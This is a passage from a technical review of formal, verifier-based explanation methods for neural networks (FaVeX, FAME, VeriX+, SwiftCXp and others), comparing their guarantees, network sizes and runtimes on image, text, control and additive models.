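On the fully connected networks, the verifier had a limit of 300 seconds per query, which it can rarely have reached. The 100 CIFAR-10 explanations took less than 1,400 seconds in total, so at most four queries can have timed out. Nearly all of these explanations should therefore be minimal, although De Palma and colleagues don't report how many are.

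With a limit of 60 seconds per query, explaining a prediction of the convolutional network CNN-7 took about four hours on MNIST and seven on CIFAR-10. The verifier didn't find a counterexample for any of the pixels that the algorithm kept, so each is in the explanation only because a query remained undecided. The explanations cover 58% of the MNIST image and 71% of the CIFAR-10 image, and we can't tell how many of these pixels are necessary.

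The likely reason is that, as the algorithm frees more pixels, the verifier's lower bound on the margin drops to zero long before the true margin does. Freeing one more pixel then changes the true margin very little, so there is usually no counterexample to find, but the bound is too loose to prove that. The algorithm fixes each undecided pixel again before it tests the next, so every later query has the same problem.

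CNN-7 is also unusually easy to verify for its size. De Palma and colleagues took it from research on certified training, which optimises a network so that verifiers can prove its predictions robust. The training radius was 0.2 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10. An ordinary network with 230,000 ReLUs would probably have much looser bounds, and the verifier might free hardly any pixels at the same radii.

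However, these radii are large for this field. A CIFAR-10 pixel could change by 16 brightness levels out of 256, compared with about a quarter of one level in Bassan and colleagues' experiments on the same dataset.

### Separating counterexamples from unknowns

For networks where standard explanations are this uninformative, De Palma and colleagues propose verifier-optimal explanations. These divide the features into three groups: those the verifier has proved can vary together without changing the prediction, those for which it has found a counterexample, and those whose status remains unknown. The last two groups form the explanation, and fixing every feature in them guarantees the prediction.

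When a feature is undecided, deletion fixes it again, but the new algorithm leaves it free in all later queries. Those queries then cover more inputs, which makes counterexamples more common and easier to find. If the verifier decides every query, the result is an ordinary minimal explanation.

| Network | Dataset | Pixels with a counterexample | Unknown pixels | Time (s) | Time for a standard explanation (s) |
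|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-3 | MNIST | 160 | 94 | 613 | 2,690 |
| CNN-3 | CIFAR-10 | 210 | 252 | 1,151 | 8,984 |
| CNN-7 | MNIST | 207 | 249 | 4,447 | 14,318 |
| CNN-7 | CIFAR-10 | 467 | 266 | 6,533 | 25,487 |

An explanation of CNN-7 now takes 74 minutes on MNIST and 109 minutes on CIFAR-10. The pixel sets are less than 3% larger than the standard ones, and the verifier finds counterexamples for almost half of the pixels on MNIST and almost two thirds on CIFAR-10. For one MNIST digit, De Palma and colleagues show that the pixels with counterexamples outline a recognisable change into another digit, while the full set covers too much of the image to be useful.

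A counterexample proves less here than in a minimal explanation. It shows that the prediction can change if this feature and all the unknown ones are free, but not that the feature has to stay fixed once the unknown features are fixed too, as they are in the explanation. In De Palma and colleagues' breast cancer example, the standard explanation was {6, 7, 9}, and the verifier proved that feature 8 could vary. To compute the verifier-optimal explanation, the algorithm leaves feature 7 free after the verifier times out on it, and the verifier then finds a counterexample for feature 8. The explanation grows to {6, 7, 8, 9}, with counterexamples for 6, 8 and 9, even though fixing 6, 7 and 9 is enough. The formal definition excludes features like 8, which the verifier could free without help, but the algorithm doesn't test for them.

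The two labels can even be reversed. Suppose the algorithm tests the features of the three-feature network in the order 2, 1, 3, with free features ranging over their whole domain. It frees feature 2, and if the next query is undecided, feature 1 becomes unknown and stays free. With all three features free, the verifier finds the counterexample (0, 0, 0) for feature 3. Yet feature 1 alone is sufficient, and feature 3 is unnecessary. De Palma and colleagues regard features with counterexamples as more important than unknown ones. The proof doesn't guarantee this, though it may often be true in practice.

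FaVeX's speed-ups are also smaller on these networks. Compared with testing the pixels one by one, it took 44% less time for CNN-7 on MNIST, but only 5% less on CIFAR-10. Reusing branches had almost no effect. De Palma and colleagues attribute this to the number of ReLUs, since with so many to choose from, a split that helps one query is unlikely to help the next.

From CNN-3 to CNN-7, the number of ReLUs grows about ninefold and the time on MNIST about sevenfold. The increase in time understates the added difficulty because the verifier has a time limit on each query. Harder queries instead leave more pixels unknown, and their number rises from 94 to 249.

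### How FAME frees many pixels at once

The explainer in *FAME* (ICLR 2026) also accepts undecided queries in order to run faster. FaVeX runs the verifier on one set of features after another, while FAME checks many sets with a single computation of linear bounds.

For each rival class, these bounds give a linear function of the input that is never smaller than the rival's score minus the predicted class's score. If the function's value on the given input is −10, it can rise by up to 10 without exceeding zero. Freeing a feature raises the function by at most the size of the feature's weight times the distance the feature can move. These maximum increases add up, so a set of features can vary together if their total stays within this limit for every rival. *FAME* calls this test a batch certificate.

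Finding the largest set within all the budgets is a knapsack problem, which is NP-hard when there are more than two classes. FAME therefore selects features greedily. For each feature, it computes what share of each rival's budget the feature would use, and it frees the feature whose largest share is smallest. An example in the paper has two rivals with budgets of 10 and 20:

| Feature | Cost for rival 1 | Cost for rival 2 | Largest share of a budget |
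|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| B | 7 | 4 | 70% |
| C | 3 | 3 | 30% |

FAME frees C first and then A, which together use 5 of the 10 and 11 of the 20. Freeing B as well would use 12 for rival 1, which is over the limit of 10, so B stays fixed. In the experiments, a MILP solver that found the best possible selection took about ten times as long as FAME and freed, on average, fewer than nine extra features in a single round.

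The bounds have to hold for every input that the freed features can produce, but FAME must compute them before it chooses which features to free. Bounds computed with all features free would often be too loose to free any. FAME therefore computes bounds for inputs that differ from the given one in at most m features, whichever those are, so the bounds are valid for any batch of up to m features. After it frees a batch, it computes new bounds for inputs in which the freed features and at most m others vary, and selects again. Once no batch succeeds, it tests the remaining features individually with linear bounds.

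The bounds cannot free any more features in the resulting set, so the set is minimal relative to the bounds. A more exact verifier might still free more. To obtain a proven minimal explanation, FAME first runs attacks to find features that must stay fixed, then passes the undecided ones to VeriX+ with the complete verifier Marabou.

### What the comparison with VeriX+ shows

FAME's developers compared it with VeriX+ on four networks, at a radius of 0.05 for MNIST and 0.01 for traffic signs. Each cell gives the average number of pixels and the time:

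| Network | VeriX+ | FAME, bounds only | FAME with exact refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-FC | 280 in 13.87 s | 225 in 8.78 s | 224 in 13.72 s |
| MNIST-CNN | 160 in 56.72 s | 122 in 5.60 s | 114 in 33.75 s |
| GTSRB-FC | 313 in 56.18 s | 333 in 5.26 s | 333 in 9.26 s |
| GTSRB-CNN | 338 in 185.03 s | 322 in 7.42 s | 322 in 138.12 s |

FAME's headline speed-up of 25 times comes from GTSRB-CNN, where it took 7.42 seconds and VeriX+ took 185.03, but FAME's guarantee in that run was weaker. With exact refinement, which gives the same guarantee as VeriX+, FAME took 138.12 seconds and was only 1.3 times as fast. On MNIST-FC the two methods took almost the same time, and on GTSRB-FC FAME was six times as fast.

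Exact refinement removed very few pixels. On GTSRB-CNN the average explanation size didn't change, so if Marabou decided every query, the explanations found with linear bounds were already minimal and the extra two minutes were spent only on proving it. On MNIST-CNN, refinement removed about nine pixels out of 122. *FAME* also reports a worst-case estimate of how far its explanations are from minimal, based on the features for which the attacks found no counterexample. That estimate was 104 pixels on MNIST-CNN and 220 on GTSRB-CNN, far more than refinement removed.

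FAME's explanations were smaller than VeriX+'s on three of the four networks but larger on GTSRB-FC, which contradicts the paper's claim that FAME consistently produces smaller ones. The two methods free the features in different orders, so either can find the smaller explanation.

The paper lists only 20 ReLUs for each of these networks, which it describes as medium to large. The fully connected ones have two hidden layers of ten neurons. For the convolutional ones, as for those in the VeriX experiments, no activation function is listed after the convolutions, so all their ReLUs are in one dense layer. The traffic sign network behind the 25-fold speed-up has fewer than 5,000 parameters. All four networks have the same number of ReLUs as the smallest network in the FaVeX experiments.

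### The result for a residual network

The evidence that FAME can handle larger networks is in an appendix, which covers ResNet-2B, a CIFAR-10 classifier from a competition for verifiers. The network has two residual blocks, in which the block's input skips some layers and is added to their output. The listed layers have a little over 100,000 parameters and, if a ReLU follows each convolution, about 6,200 ReLUs. The network's developers had trained it against attacks with a radius of 2/255, the same radius that FAME used for the explanations.

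Each feature was one of the image's 1,024 pixels, whose three colour values could change independently. On 100 images, a single round of batch freeing released an average of 5.5 pixels because the initial bounds were loose. Repeating the rounds and computing new bounds after each one raised the average to 476 pixels, or 46% of the image. This took 1,935 seconds (about 32 minutes) per image on a server with an A100 graphics processor. VeriX+ with Marabou ran out of time or memory on this network, so there are no proven minimal explanations to compare with.

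The appendix also gives a lower average of 241 freed pixels for the complete procedure, which adds tests of individual pixels. Those tests can only free more pixels, so the two averages presumably cover different sets of images. The explanations keep about 783 of the 1,024 pixels by the lower average and about 548 by the higher one. The developers expect tighter bounds to reduce these numbers.

### Whose network is larger?

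*FAME* claims to be the first method to scale to large neural networks while reducing the size of the explanation. This is hard to defend if network size is measured by the number of ReLUs. ResNet-2B has about a quarter as many ReLUs as CNN-3 and less than a thirtieth as many as CNN-7. VeriX had already produced sufficient sets for a traffic sign network with 106,416 ReLUs in 2022, using only linear bounds. It is more plausible that *FAME* produced the first formal explanations for a residual network of this kind.

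FAME's experiment has advantages that the ReLU count doesn't measure. It covers 100 images, while the CNN-7 results cover only three from each dataset, too few for a reliable average. FAME was also faster per image, but its radius was an eighth of the one used for CNN-7 on CIFAR-10.

De Palma and colleagues claim that FaVeX makes formal explanations "practical and meaningful at scale". The number of ReLUs supports "at scale" better than the explanations support "practical and meaningful". Each explanation takes more than an hour to compute and contains 457 of 784 pixels, or 733 of 1,024, divided into two groups whose labels don't settle which pixels are necessary. De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that CNN-7 is small compared with many networks in use and was trained to be easy to verify.

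### Other work from 2026 changes the question or the network

Some newer explainers avoid the difficulty of large networks by proving a different property. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) presents ViTaX, which considers a single rival class chosen by the user, such as a speed limit sign that a car might confuse with a stop sign. ViTaX ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect the choice between the two classes. It then looks for the largest set of top-ranked pixels that can all vary within ε without the rival scoring higher than the predicted class. Binary search finds this set in about ten queries for a 784-pixel image.

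ViTaX highlights the pixels that may change, whereas an abductive explanation contains those that must stay fixed. In the three-feature network, with features ranging over their whole domain, both methods can return feature 1. With ViTaX, this means that the prediction stays the same however feature 1 changes, while with an abductive explanation it means that the prediction stays the same however the other two features change. ViTaX also doesn't rule out that a third class could score higher than the predicted one, so its results don't belong in the same ranking.

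*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher et al., 2026) instead changes the network, using neural additive models, which add up the outputs of separate small networks. If each small network reads only one feature, an explainer can find a minimum explanation with a number of queries that grows linearly with the number of features. If each reads several features, the problem becomes as hard as for general networks, even when there is a fixed limit on how many features each can read.

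To get around this, Refaeli and colleagues use a stricter form of sufficiency, in which a shared free feature can take a different value in each small network. Suppose two small networks share feature 2, and the prediction holds while the sum of their outputs is at least 0. If feature 2 is 0, their outputs are −2 and 3, and if it is 1, they are 3 and −2. The sum is always 1, so feature 2 can be free under ordinary sufficiency. Under the stricter form, feature 2 can be 0 in the first network and 1 in the second, which gives a sum of −4, so it has to stay fixed.

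The worst-case losses of the small networks now add up, much as in FAME's batch certificate, so a MILP solver can search for the smallest set of fixed features that keeps the total loss within the margin. This set is always sufficient in the ordinary sense, but a smaller sufficient set may exist. If the small networks share few features, a second method finds a true minimum explanation. Both methods depend on the additive structure, so they don't help with a network like CNN-7.

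### The largest network for each guarantee

For ordinary ReLU networks, these are the largest with a reasonably well-documented guarantee:

| Guarantee | Network | ReLUs | Parameters | Features | ε | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Tabular data (Ignatiev and colleagues) | up to 20 | under 1,000 | up to 22 | whole domain | about 0.3 to 5 s |
| Minimal, any input in the domain | Two MNIST digits (Ignatiev and colleagues) | up to 20 | 15,700 | 784 | whole domain | 53 s |
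| Minimal within a radius, few features | ACAS Xu (Huang and Marques-Silva) | 300 | 13,000 | 5 | 0.1 | median 494 s |
| Minimal within a radius, images | FC-50x2 on CIFAR-10 (De Palma and colleagues) | 100 | 157,000 | 1,024 | 2/255 | 14 s |
| Sufficient, minimal relative to linear bounds | ResNet-2B (*FAME*) | about 6,200 | over 100,000 | 1,024 | 2/255 | about 32 min |
| Sufficient | CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 (De Palma and colleagues) | 230,000 | 17.2 million | 1,024 | 16/255 | 109 min |

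FC-50x2 is listed here on the assumption that few of its queries timed out, as the short runtimes suggest. The CIFAR-10 network of Bassan and colleagues, with about 4.2 million parameters, would replace it if their verifier decided every query on the full network, but they don't report whether it did. Their radius was also about an eighth of the one used for FC-50x2.

The table excludes networks with restricted weights or inputs. Shi and colleagues computed minimum explanations for a network with 59 threshold neurons and 256 black-and-white input pixels, the largest network of this kind to have them.

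## Do contrastive explanations scale any further?

Contrastive explanations scale further if the user doesn't need proof that they contain no unnecessary features. An adversarial attack can find a set of features whose change alters the prediction, even on a network far too large for a solver. Proving that every feature in the set is necessary still requires a verifier, and the published results don't suggest that this scales to larger networks than abductive explanations do.

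### One counterexample and many proofs

Changing the features in which a counterexample differs from the given input is enough to change the prediction. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* calls the set of these features a weak contrastive explanation, because it may include features that did not have to change.

In the three-feature network, the counterexample (0, 0, 0) differs from the input (1, 1, 1) in every feature, so it gives the set {1, 2, 3}. Freeing only features 1 and 2 is enough to change the prediction, but to show that {1, 2} is minimal, the verifier must prove that the prediction holds when either feature is free on its own. A contrastive explanation with k features needs one counterexample and k such proofs, each with k − 1 of those features free, whereas an abductive explanation with k features needs one proof and k counterexamples.

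This helps small contrastive explanations. For an image with 1,024 pixels, a contrastive explanation of 60 pixels requires proofs with 59 free pixels, while an abductive explanation of the same size requires a proof with 964. But the lowest margin in each of the 60 proofs is probably already near zero, because freeing the remaining pixel would allow the prediction to change, and a single pixel rarely moves the margin far within a small radius. Linear bounds are often too loose to verify such a small margin, and the verifier then has to branch.

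The perturbation radius also has opposite effects on the two kinds of explanation. In the three-feature network, the prediction can't change at a radius of 0.3, so there is no contrastive explanation. At 0.7 the only one is {1, 2, 3}, and at 1 there are two, {1, 2} and {1, 3}. A set of features that can change the prediction at one radius can also change it at every larger radius, so the smallest contrastive explanation never grows as the radius increases.

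Huang and Marques-Silva gave a deletion algorithm for contrastive explanations in 2023, but they timed only abductive ones. Their results for networks with 300 ReLUs therefore don't show how long a contrastive explanation would take to compute.

### Where an attack can replace the verifier

An attack typically follows the network's gradients towards a different class. This takes only forward and backward passes through the network, so it avoids the exponential search over ReLU states. One more forward pass confirms that the counterexample is genuine.

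Repeated attacks can also shrink the set that the first one found. The program fixes some of the changed features, attacks again, and continues with the smaller set if the attack succeeds. It can stop at any time and still return a set that is certain to work. But a failed attack doesn't prove that a feature is necessary, or that the prediction has no contrastive explanation within the radius.

Finding a counterexample is the first step toward a contrastive explanation. De Palma and Urban found counterexamples on CNN-7, which has 230,000 ReLUs, but they warn that finding even one can become infeasible on networks trained to resist attacks.

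The first counterexample is also a poor explanation by itself. Many tiny changes add up, and when the search may move every pixel by ε, nothing limits how many it changes. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2024) reports that the first counterexample changed 99% of the pixels on traffic signs and between 49% and 72% on handwritten digits. The share is lower for digits, probably because a black background pixel can't get any darker.

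### Shrinking the set on image classifiers

Their baseline orders the features and uses binary search to find the shortest initial stretch that allows a counterexample when freed. The last feature of that stretch belongs to the explanation, and all later features can be fixed. The search then repeats on the remaining features. In the three-feature network with the order 1, 2, 3, freeing feature 1 alone gives no counterexample, but freeing 1 and 2 does, so feature 2 is in the explanation and feature 3 stays fixed. Freeing feature 2 alone gives no counterexample either, so feature 1 is also in the explanation, and the result is {1, 2}.

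Finding one member of the explanation among 784 pixels takes up to about ten queries. The search therefore needs fewer queries than simple deletion, which takes 784, only if the explanation has fewer than about 80 pixels.

The new algorithm, SwiftCXp, splits the remaining features at up to 30 points instead of one and runs the queries in parallel. If the verifier proves that no counterexample exists with 200 features free, none exists with only 100 of those features free, so the program can stop a query about those 100 early.

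SwiftCXp also tests whether up to 30 features are all necessary. Each query fixes one of them and leaves the other candidates free. If every query ends in a proof, all of the tested features belong to the explanation. Counterexamples from different queries can't be combined the way proofs can, so when the algorithm finds several, it fixes only one feature. The parallel test for abductive explanations swaps the roles of proofs and counterexamples.

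Izza and Marques-Silva used the complete verifier MN-BaB, with a limit of four hours per explanation. Binary search ran on two processor cores and SwiftCXp on 60:

| Network | ε | Changed by the first counterexample | Pixels in the explanation | Binary search | SwiftCXp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small dense | 0.08 | 49% | 66 | 75 s, 35% timed out | 91 s |
| Digits, dense | 0.08 | 59% | 186 | 611 s, 20% timed out | 588 s |
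| Digits, convolutional | 0.15 | 72% | 572 | all timed out | 933 s |
| Traffic signs, dense | 0.15 | 99% | 216 | all timed out | 68 s |
| Traffic signs, small convolutional | 0.008 | 99% | 130 | all timed out | 18 s |

The paper's caption calls these explanations abductive, apparently by mistake, since the text and the algorithm are about contrastive ones. SwiftCXp finished on every image, a clear improvement over binary search. The paper's claim that it significantly outperforms binary search on every network is harder to accept for the two dense digit networks, where SwiftCXp's average times are similar or worse despite using 30 times as many cores. However, the averages for binary search presumably leave out the runs that timed out, which would make it look faster.

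The baseline, binary search, is also weak. On the larger dense digit network, it made 1,235 queries on average, more than the 784 that deletion would have needed. Izza and Marques-Silva did not time deletion, so part of SwiftCXp's advantage may come from the choice of baseline.

The result for the convolutional digit network deserves some caution because the explanation has 572 pixels, or 73% of the image, so the search removed almost nothing from the first counterexample. If the set is minimal, fixing any one of those pixels rules out every counterexample, which is possible if the radius is only just large enough for the prediction to change. The set could also be this large because the verifier left queries undecided, which would make it a weak explanation. The paper doesn't report how often that happened.

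The paper doesn't give the number of ReLUs or parameters in any of these networks. Izza and Marques-Silva describe their results as evidence of scalability on large networks, but the published figures aren't enough to check this.

### The nearest input with a different prediction

A related line of work looks for the nearest counterfactual, the input closest to the given one that is classified differently. A rejected loan applicant, for example, may care more about how much the fields have to change than about how many have to change.

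How many features change depends on how one measures distance. In the three-feature network, an input near (1, 1, 1) gets class 0 once 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ has fallen from 4 to 1.5:

| Quantity to minimise | A nearest input with class 0 | Features changed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changed features (ℓ₀) | (0, 0.5, 1) | 1 and 2 |
| Sum of the changes (ℓ₁) | (0, 0.5, 1) or (0, 0.75, 0.75) | two or three |
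| Straight-line distance (ℓ₂) | about (0.17, 0.58, 0.58) | all three |
| Largest single change (ℓ∞) | (0.375, 0.375, 0.375) | all three |

Each of the last two inputs is the nearest possible one by its own distance measure, but neither changes a minimal set of features. Changing only features 1 and 2 would be enough, though each would have to move further. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) likewise separates explainers that return minimal sets of features, those that return sets of the smallest size, and those that minimise a distance, and notes that they may give different explanations.

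With the first objective, the changed features form a minimum contrastive explanation. This is easier to compute than a minimum abductive explanation because a solver can find the features and their new values in a single search. A MILP encoding needs only one extra binary variable per feature to record whether the feature has changed, and the solver minimises the sum of these variables.

An early solver-based method, from *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (2019), uses an SMT solver to check whether a counterfactual exists within a given distance. It repeats this check in a binary search to find the distance to the nearest counterfactual, to a chosen accuracy. According to *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations* (Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues, 2020), this solver might never finish on a network with as few as 20 neurons.

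Mohammadi and colleagues replaced it with MILP. One version starts with a very small distance and doubles it until the solver finds a counterfactual, then narrows the distance by binary search. A short distance leaves the solver fewer undecided ReLUs, as a small perturbation radius does. Another version makes the distance itself the objective and solves one larger problem. In both cases, the guarantee depends on proving that no counterfactual exists closer to the input, up to a small tolerance.

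The tests used networks with two hidden layers of 10 ReLUs each and between 200 and 640 parameters in total. The data covered income, credit and repeat offending, with 51, 20 and 7 input values respectively. The tests ran 500 inputs per setting, with all four distances from the table above. The MILP methods were significantly faster than the SMT baseline and also handled the straight-line distance on the income and credit data, where the SMT-based methods failed.

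The MILP version that minimizes distance was also faster than DiCE, a gradient-based method without guarantees, and found closer counterfactuals. On larger networks for the income and credit data, DiCE's runtime grew more slowly, but its counterfactuals were still much further away.

The guarantee became less reliable in deeper networks. In theory, the MILP methods find a counterfactual for every input that has one. When Mohammadi and colleagues added layers to the network that predicts repeat offending, one version succeeded on 99.1% of inputs and the other on 93.7%. They attribute the failures to rounding problems in the solver, which can also make it return a counterfactual that isn't the nearest.

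### Why complete lists are out of reach

A prediction can have many explanations, and a user may want all of them, for instance to check whether a sensitive feature such as age appears in any. Izza and Marques-Silva use a method based on MARCO, an algorithm for listing the causes of a contradiction in a logical formula. A SAT solver picks a set of features to free, and the verifier looks for a counterexample. If it finds one, the program shrinks the set to a contrastive explanation. Otherwise, it shrinks the set of fixed features to an abductive explanation. It then adds a clause to the SAT formula to exclude sets that would lead to the same explanation.

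On the three-feature network, the solver might first propose freeing feature 1 alone. The prediction holds, which gives the abductive explanation {2, 3}, so every later proposal has to free feature 2 or 3. Freeing feature 2 alone gives the abductive explanation {1}, so later proposals also have to free feature 1. The smallest sets that meet both conditions are {1, 2} and {1, 3}, which are the two contrastive explanations. The SAT solver then proves that no proposals remain, so the list is complete.

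The number of explanations can grow exponentially with the number of features. In the symmetric network on which the hitting-set algorithm stalled, any k of the n features form an abductive explanation, and any n − k + 1 form a contrastive one. With 14 features and k = 8, there are 3,003 abductive and 3,432 contrastive explanations. With 784 features and k = 392, there are more than 10²³⁴ of each.

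Even a short list of contrastive explanations can take a long time to complete. If 40 features form 20 separate pairs, and the prediction changes only when both features of some pair change, there are 20 contrastive explanations. An abductive explanation has to fix one feature from each pair, so there are 2²⁰, or about a million. MARCO could find the 20 contrastive explanations early, but it would have to go through the million or so abductive ones before stopping.

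On trained image networks, Izza and Marques-Silva stopped after 100 contrastive explanations per image. This took 253 seconds on average for the small convolutional network for traffic signs and 7,133 seconds (about two hours) for the larger dense network for digits. They don't say how many explanations these images have in total.

Each pixel's score is the share of the listed explanations that contain it. For one traffic sign, the 100 explanations averaged 59 pixels each but together covered only 160 different pixels, which suggests that a fairly small part of the image matters. But the 100 explanations are not a random sample, because the SAT solver determines which ones the program finds first, and successive proposals may be similar. The scores could change if the program ran longer.

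### Compared with abductive explanations

Contrastive tools have not demonstrably handled larger networks than abductive ones with a comparable guarantee:

| Guarantee | Contrastive | Abductive |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 20 ReLUs, up to 51 input values (Mohammadi and colleagues) | up to 20 ReLUs, up to 22 features (Ignatiev and colleagues) |
| Minimal within a radius, images | sizes not published; 18 to 933 s on 60 cores (Izza and Marques-Silva) | 100 ReLUs; 14 s (De Palma and Urban) |
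| Valid but not proven minimal | 230,000 ReLUs (De Palma and Urban) | 230,000 ReLUs (De Palma and Urban) |

The contrastive entry in the last row is a by-product of FaVeX. Each counterexample it finds on CNN-7 gives a set of pixels whose change alters the prediction, but FaVeX uses the counterexamples to label individual pixels and does not shrink these sets. For this weakest guarantee, 230,000 ReLUs is unlikely to be the limit, since a successful attack on any larger network would also give such a set. No abductive counterpart takes as little computation, because even a non-minimal sufficient set needs a proof covering every allowed value of the free features, unless it fixes the whole input.

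## What has been explained besides small image classifiers?

Formal explainers have also handled short-text classifiers, sequences of decisions by a controller, and neural additive models. The text classifiers had at most about 20,000 parameters. The largest additive model had about 3 million parameters, but the explainer only had to verify one of its small networks at a time.

### Words instead of pixels

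*On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* explains networks that classify film reviews and tweets as positive or negative. Each feature is a word. An embedding turns each word into five numbers, which the explainer fixes or frees together, so a text of 100 words has 500 input values but only 100 features.

If free words could take any value in the embedding space, the explanation would usually be the whole text. Even with a radius of only 0.1, the explanation for one ten-word review had to include every word. In their main experiments, La Malfa and colleagues instead let each free word vary within the smallest box that contains its k nearest words, typically with k at 15 or 25. A proof then covers replacing all the free words at once, each with any of its k neighbours. The box also contains points that correspond to no word, so an explanation may include words that would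 be unnecessary if only real replacements were considered. Because the embedding was trained on sentiment, a word's neighbours tend to affect the prediction similarly but are not necessarily synonyms.

The networks were fully connected or convolutional, with three to six layers and 1,300 to 18,000 parameters, and took inputs of up to 100 words. The explanations are of minimum size. Ignatiev and colleagues had computed such explanations for at most 22 features, although theirs held over the whole domain.

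The hitting-set algorithm often failed to finish on these texts. La Malfa and colleagues therefore added a random search for attacks that change as few words as possible. A counterexample that changes only two words rules out far more candidates than one that changes twenty. They also tried a branch-and-bound search for the largest set of words that can be free, since the remaining words form a minimum explanation. The times in seconds for five texts were:

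| Text | ε | Hitting sets | Hitting sets with attacks | Largest free set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "insanely hilarious!" | 0.05 | 88 | 9 | 48 |
| "this one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" | 0.05 | 115 | 10 | 0.4 |
| "this one is baaaaad movie!" | 0.05 | over 7,200 | 79 | 0.8 |
| A tweet about chores | 0.1 | over 7,200 | 1,521 | 0.4 |
| A tweet asking for a reply | 0.05 | over 7,200 | 159 | 931 |

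The attacks improve the tool itself, because the network and the question stay the same. But the times remain unpredictable. With the branch-and-bound search, the average rose from 8 seconds at a radius of 0.01 to 2,540 seconds at 0.1. The published spread at 0.1 is almost as large as the average, as it would be if one text took less than a second and another took 85 minutes. All these times are for balls of radius ε, whereas the main experiments used boxes.

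La Malfa and colleagues also designed the network to be easy to verify. They represented each word with five numbers, as a compromise between accuracy and provability, whereas word embeddings commonly have hundreds.

The proofs reveal errors that sampling misses. Anchors estimated an average precision of at least 0.97 for its explanations of these classifiers, but at most 12.5% of those explanations were sufficient within the boxes. La Malfa and colleagues could repair such an explanation by adding the fewest words that make it sufficient. They also looked for predictions that depend on proper names. In principle, a single query can check for this by letting only the names vary and keeping everything else fixed. If the prediction can change, every sufficient set contains a name.

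### Several decisions in a row

VeriX explained a network for taxiing aircraft one image at a time. But a controller acts repeatedly, and each action affects its next input. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) explains a whole sequence of actions. Here, a feature is one entry of the state at one step, such as a sensor reading at step 6. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them guarantees that the action at each step stays unchanged, whatever values the other features take within their domains, provided the sequence follows the rules for moving from one state to the next.

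These rules can make explanations smaller. Suppose the three-feature network acts twice, and feature 1 keeps its value between the two steps. Fixing feature 1 at 1 in the first step then guarantees both actions. If each step were explained separately, feature 1 could appear in both explanations.

Bassan and colleagues work through the steps in order instead of putting one copy of the network per step into a single query. With 14 steps, a single query would make the verifier search a network 14 times as large. They first free features in step 1 while every later state stays fixed, so only the first action can change. When they move on to step 2, the first action is already guaranteed, so the query again needs only one copy of the network, plus the rules that connect the two states.

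They find minimum explanations by working backwards. They look for sets of features that can change the action at one step, then check whether the earlier steps can lead to such a state, changing features there too if necessary. This gives the contrastive explanations of the whole sequence, and a smallest hitting set of these is a minimum explanation.

The main test was an agent moving on a grid with obstacles. Each state had eight features, including the positions of the agent and its target, and the sequences had up to 14 steps, or 112 features in total. The verifier was Marabou, with a limit of three hours per step. The averages cover only the runs that finished:

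| Goal | Method | Time (s) | Features kept | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Each step separately | 1 | 34 | 99.9% |
| Minimal | All steps in one query | 304 | 33 | 98% |
| Minimal | Steps in order | 1 | 18 | 99.7% |
| Minimum | All steps in one query | 405 | 14 | 29.8% |
| Minimum | Steps in order | 1,396 | 7 | 17.9% |
| Minimum | Backwards | 39 | 7 | 99.7% |

The networks and the verifier were the same, so the reduction from 304 seconds to one second comes from the tool. For one path of eight steps, five features were enough to guarantee every move. These were part of the agent's position at the start and a single sensor at step 6. A second test, on a robot with nine features per state and up to eight steps, gave similar results. Bassan and colleagues describe the networks as simple and name larger systems as the next goal.

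The guarantees in the table warrant some caution. Two methods that both find a minimum explanation must agree on its size. But the single query for all steps returned explanations of up to 32 features, while the backward method never returned more than 16 and failed on only about three of the 931 runs.

Working through the steps in order can also leave unnecessary features in the explanation, if we apply the paper's formal definition literally. In the example above, the method might keep features 2 and 3 in the first step and feature 1 in the second. But fixing feature 1 in the second step also fixes it in the first, where it is sufficient by itself. Features 2 and 3 are then unnecessary, but the method never goes back to free them, so the explanation is sufficient but not minimal.

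### Networks that add up small parts

The simplest neural additive model has one small network per feature. It adds up their outputs and predicts class 1 if the total is at least 0:

b + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ) ≥ 0

This makes it much easier to find a minimum explanation. Suppose the total is 5 and must not fall below 0, and freeing features A, B, C and D can lower it by at most 1, 2, 2 and 4. Each loss depends on only one feature, so the losses add up. Freeing A, B and C lowers the total to 0 at worst, so only D has to stay fixed. If the deletion algorithm frees D and then A, the total can already fall to 0, so both B and C have to stay fixed. That explanation is minimal, but twice as large as necessary. Freeing the features with the smallest losses first always gives a minimum explanation, because replacing a free feature with one that has a smaller loss never increases the total loss.

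The algorithm in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* first sorts the features by their losses. It narrows down the lowest output of a single small network by binary search, using the verifier to check whether the output can fall below a given value. This search can stop as soon as the order of the features is clear. A second binary search then finds how many features can be free, which takes about five queries on the full model for 30 features.

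This avoids the exponential search that a minimum explanation can otherwise require, but it can take more queries than deletion. The developers say about three calls per feature are often enough, so sorting 30 features would take about 90 queries, while deletion needs 30. However, each of those 90 queries covers a single small network with one input, and the explainer can run them in parallel.

The argument also assumes a single rival class, as in the classification tests, which used two classes. With several rivals, each has its own limit, as in FAME's knapsack problem, and the best order for one may not be best for another.

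Each small network had hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 neurons. The model for breast cancer data, with 30 features, therefore had 4,800 hidden neurons and about 192,000 parameters. The following averages cover 50 inputs per dataset, with a limit of 600 seconds per explanation. Each cell gives the number of features and the time:

| Dataset | Features | ε | Additive method | Deletion, stored order | Deletion, sensitivity order |
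|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 30 | 0.01 | 4.0 in 36 s | 16.6 in 635 s | 16.3 in 637 s |
| Credit | 20 | 0.5 | 3.8 in 133 s | 12.4 in 474 s | 3.8 in 408 s |
| Home-equity loans | 23 | 0.5 | 5.6 in 318 s | 15.6 in 146 s | 9.5 in 250 s |

On the breast cancer data, deletion's average time was above the limit, so most of those runs probably stopped before testing every feature. On the home-equity data, deletion was faster, but its explanations were larger.

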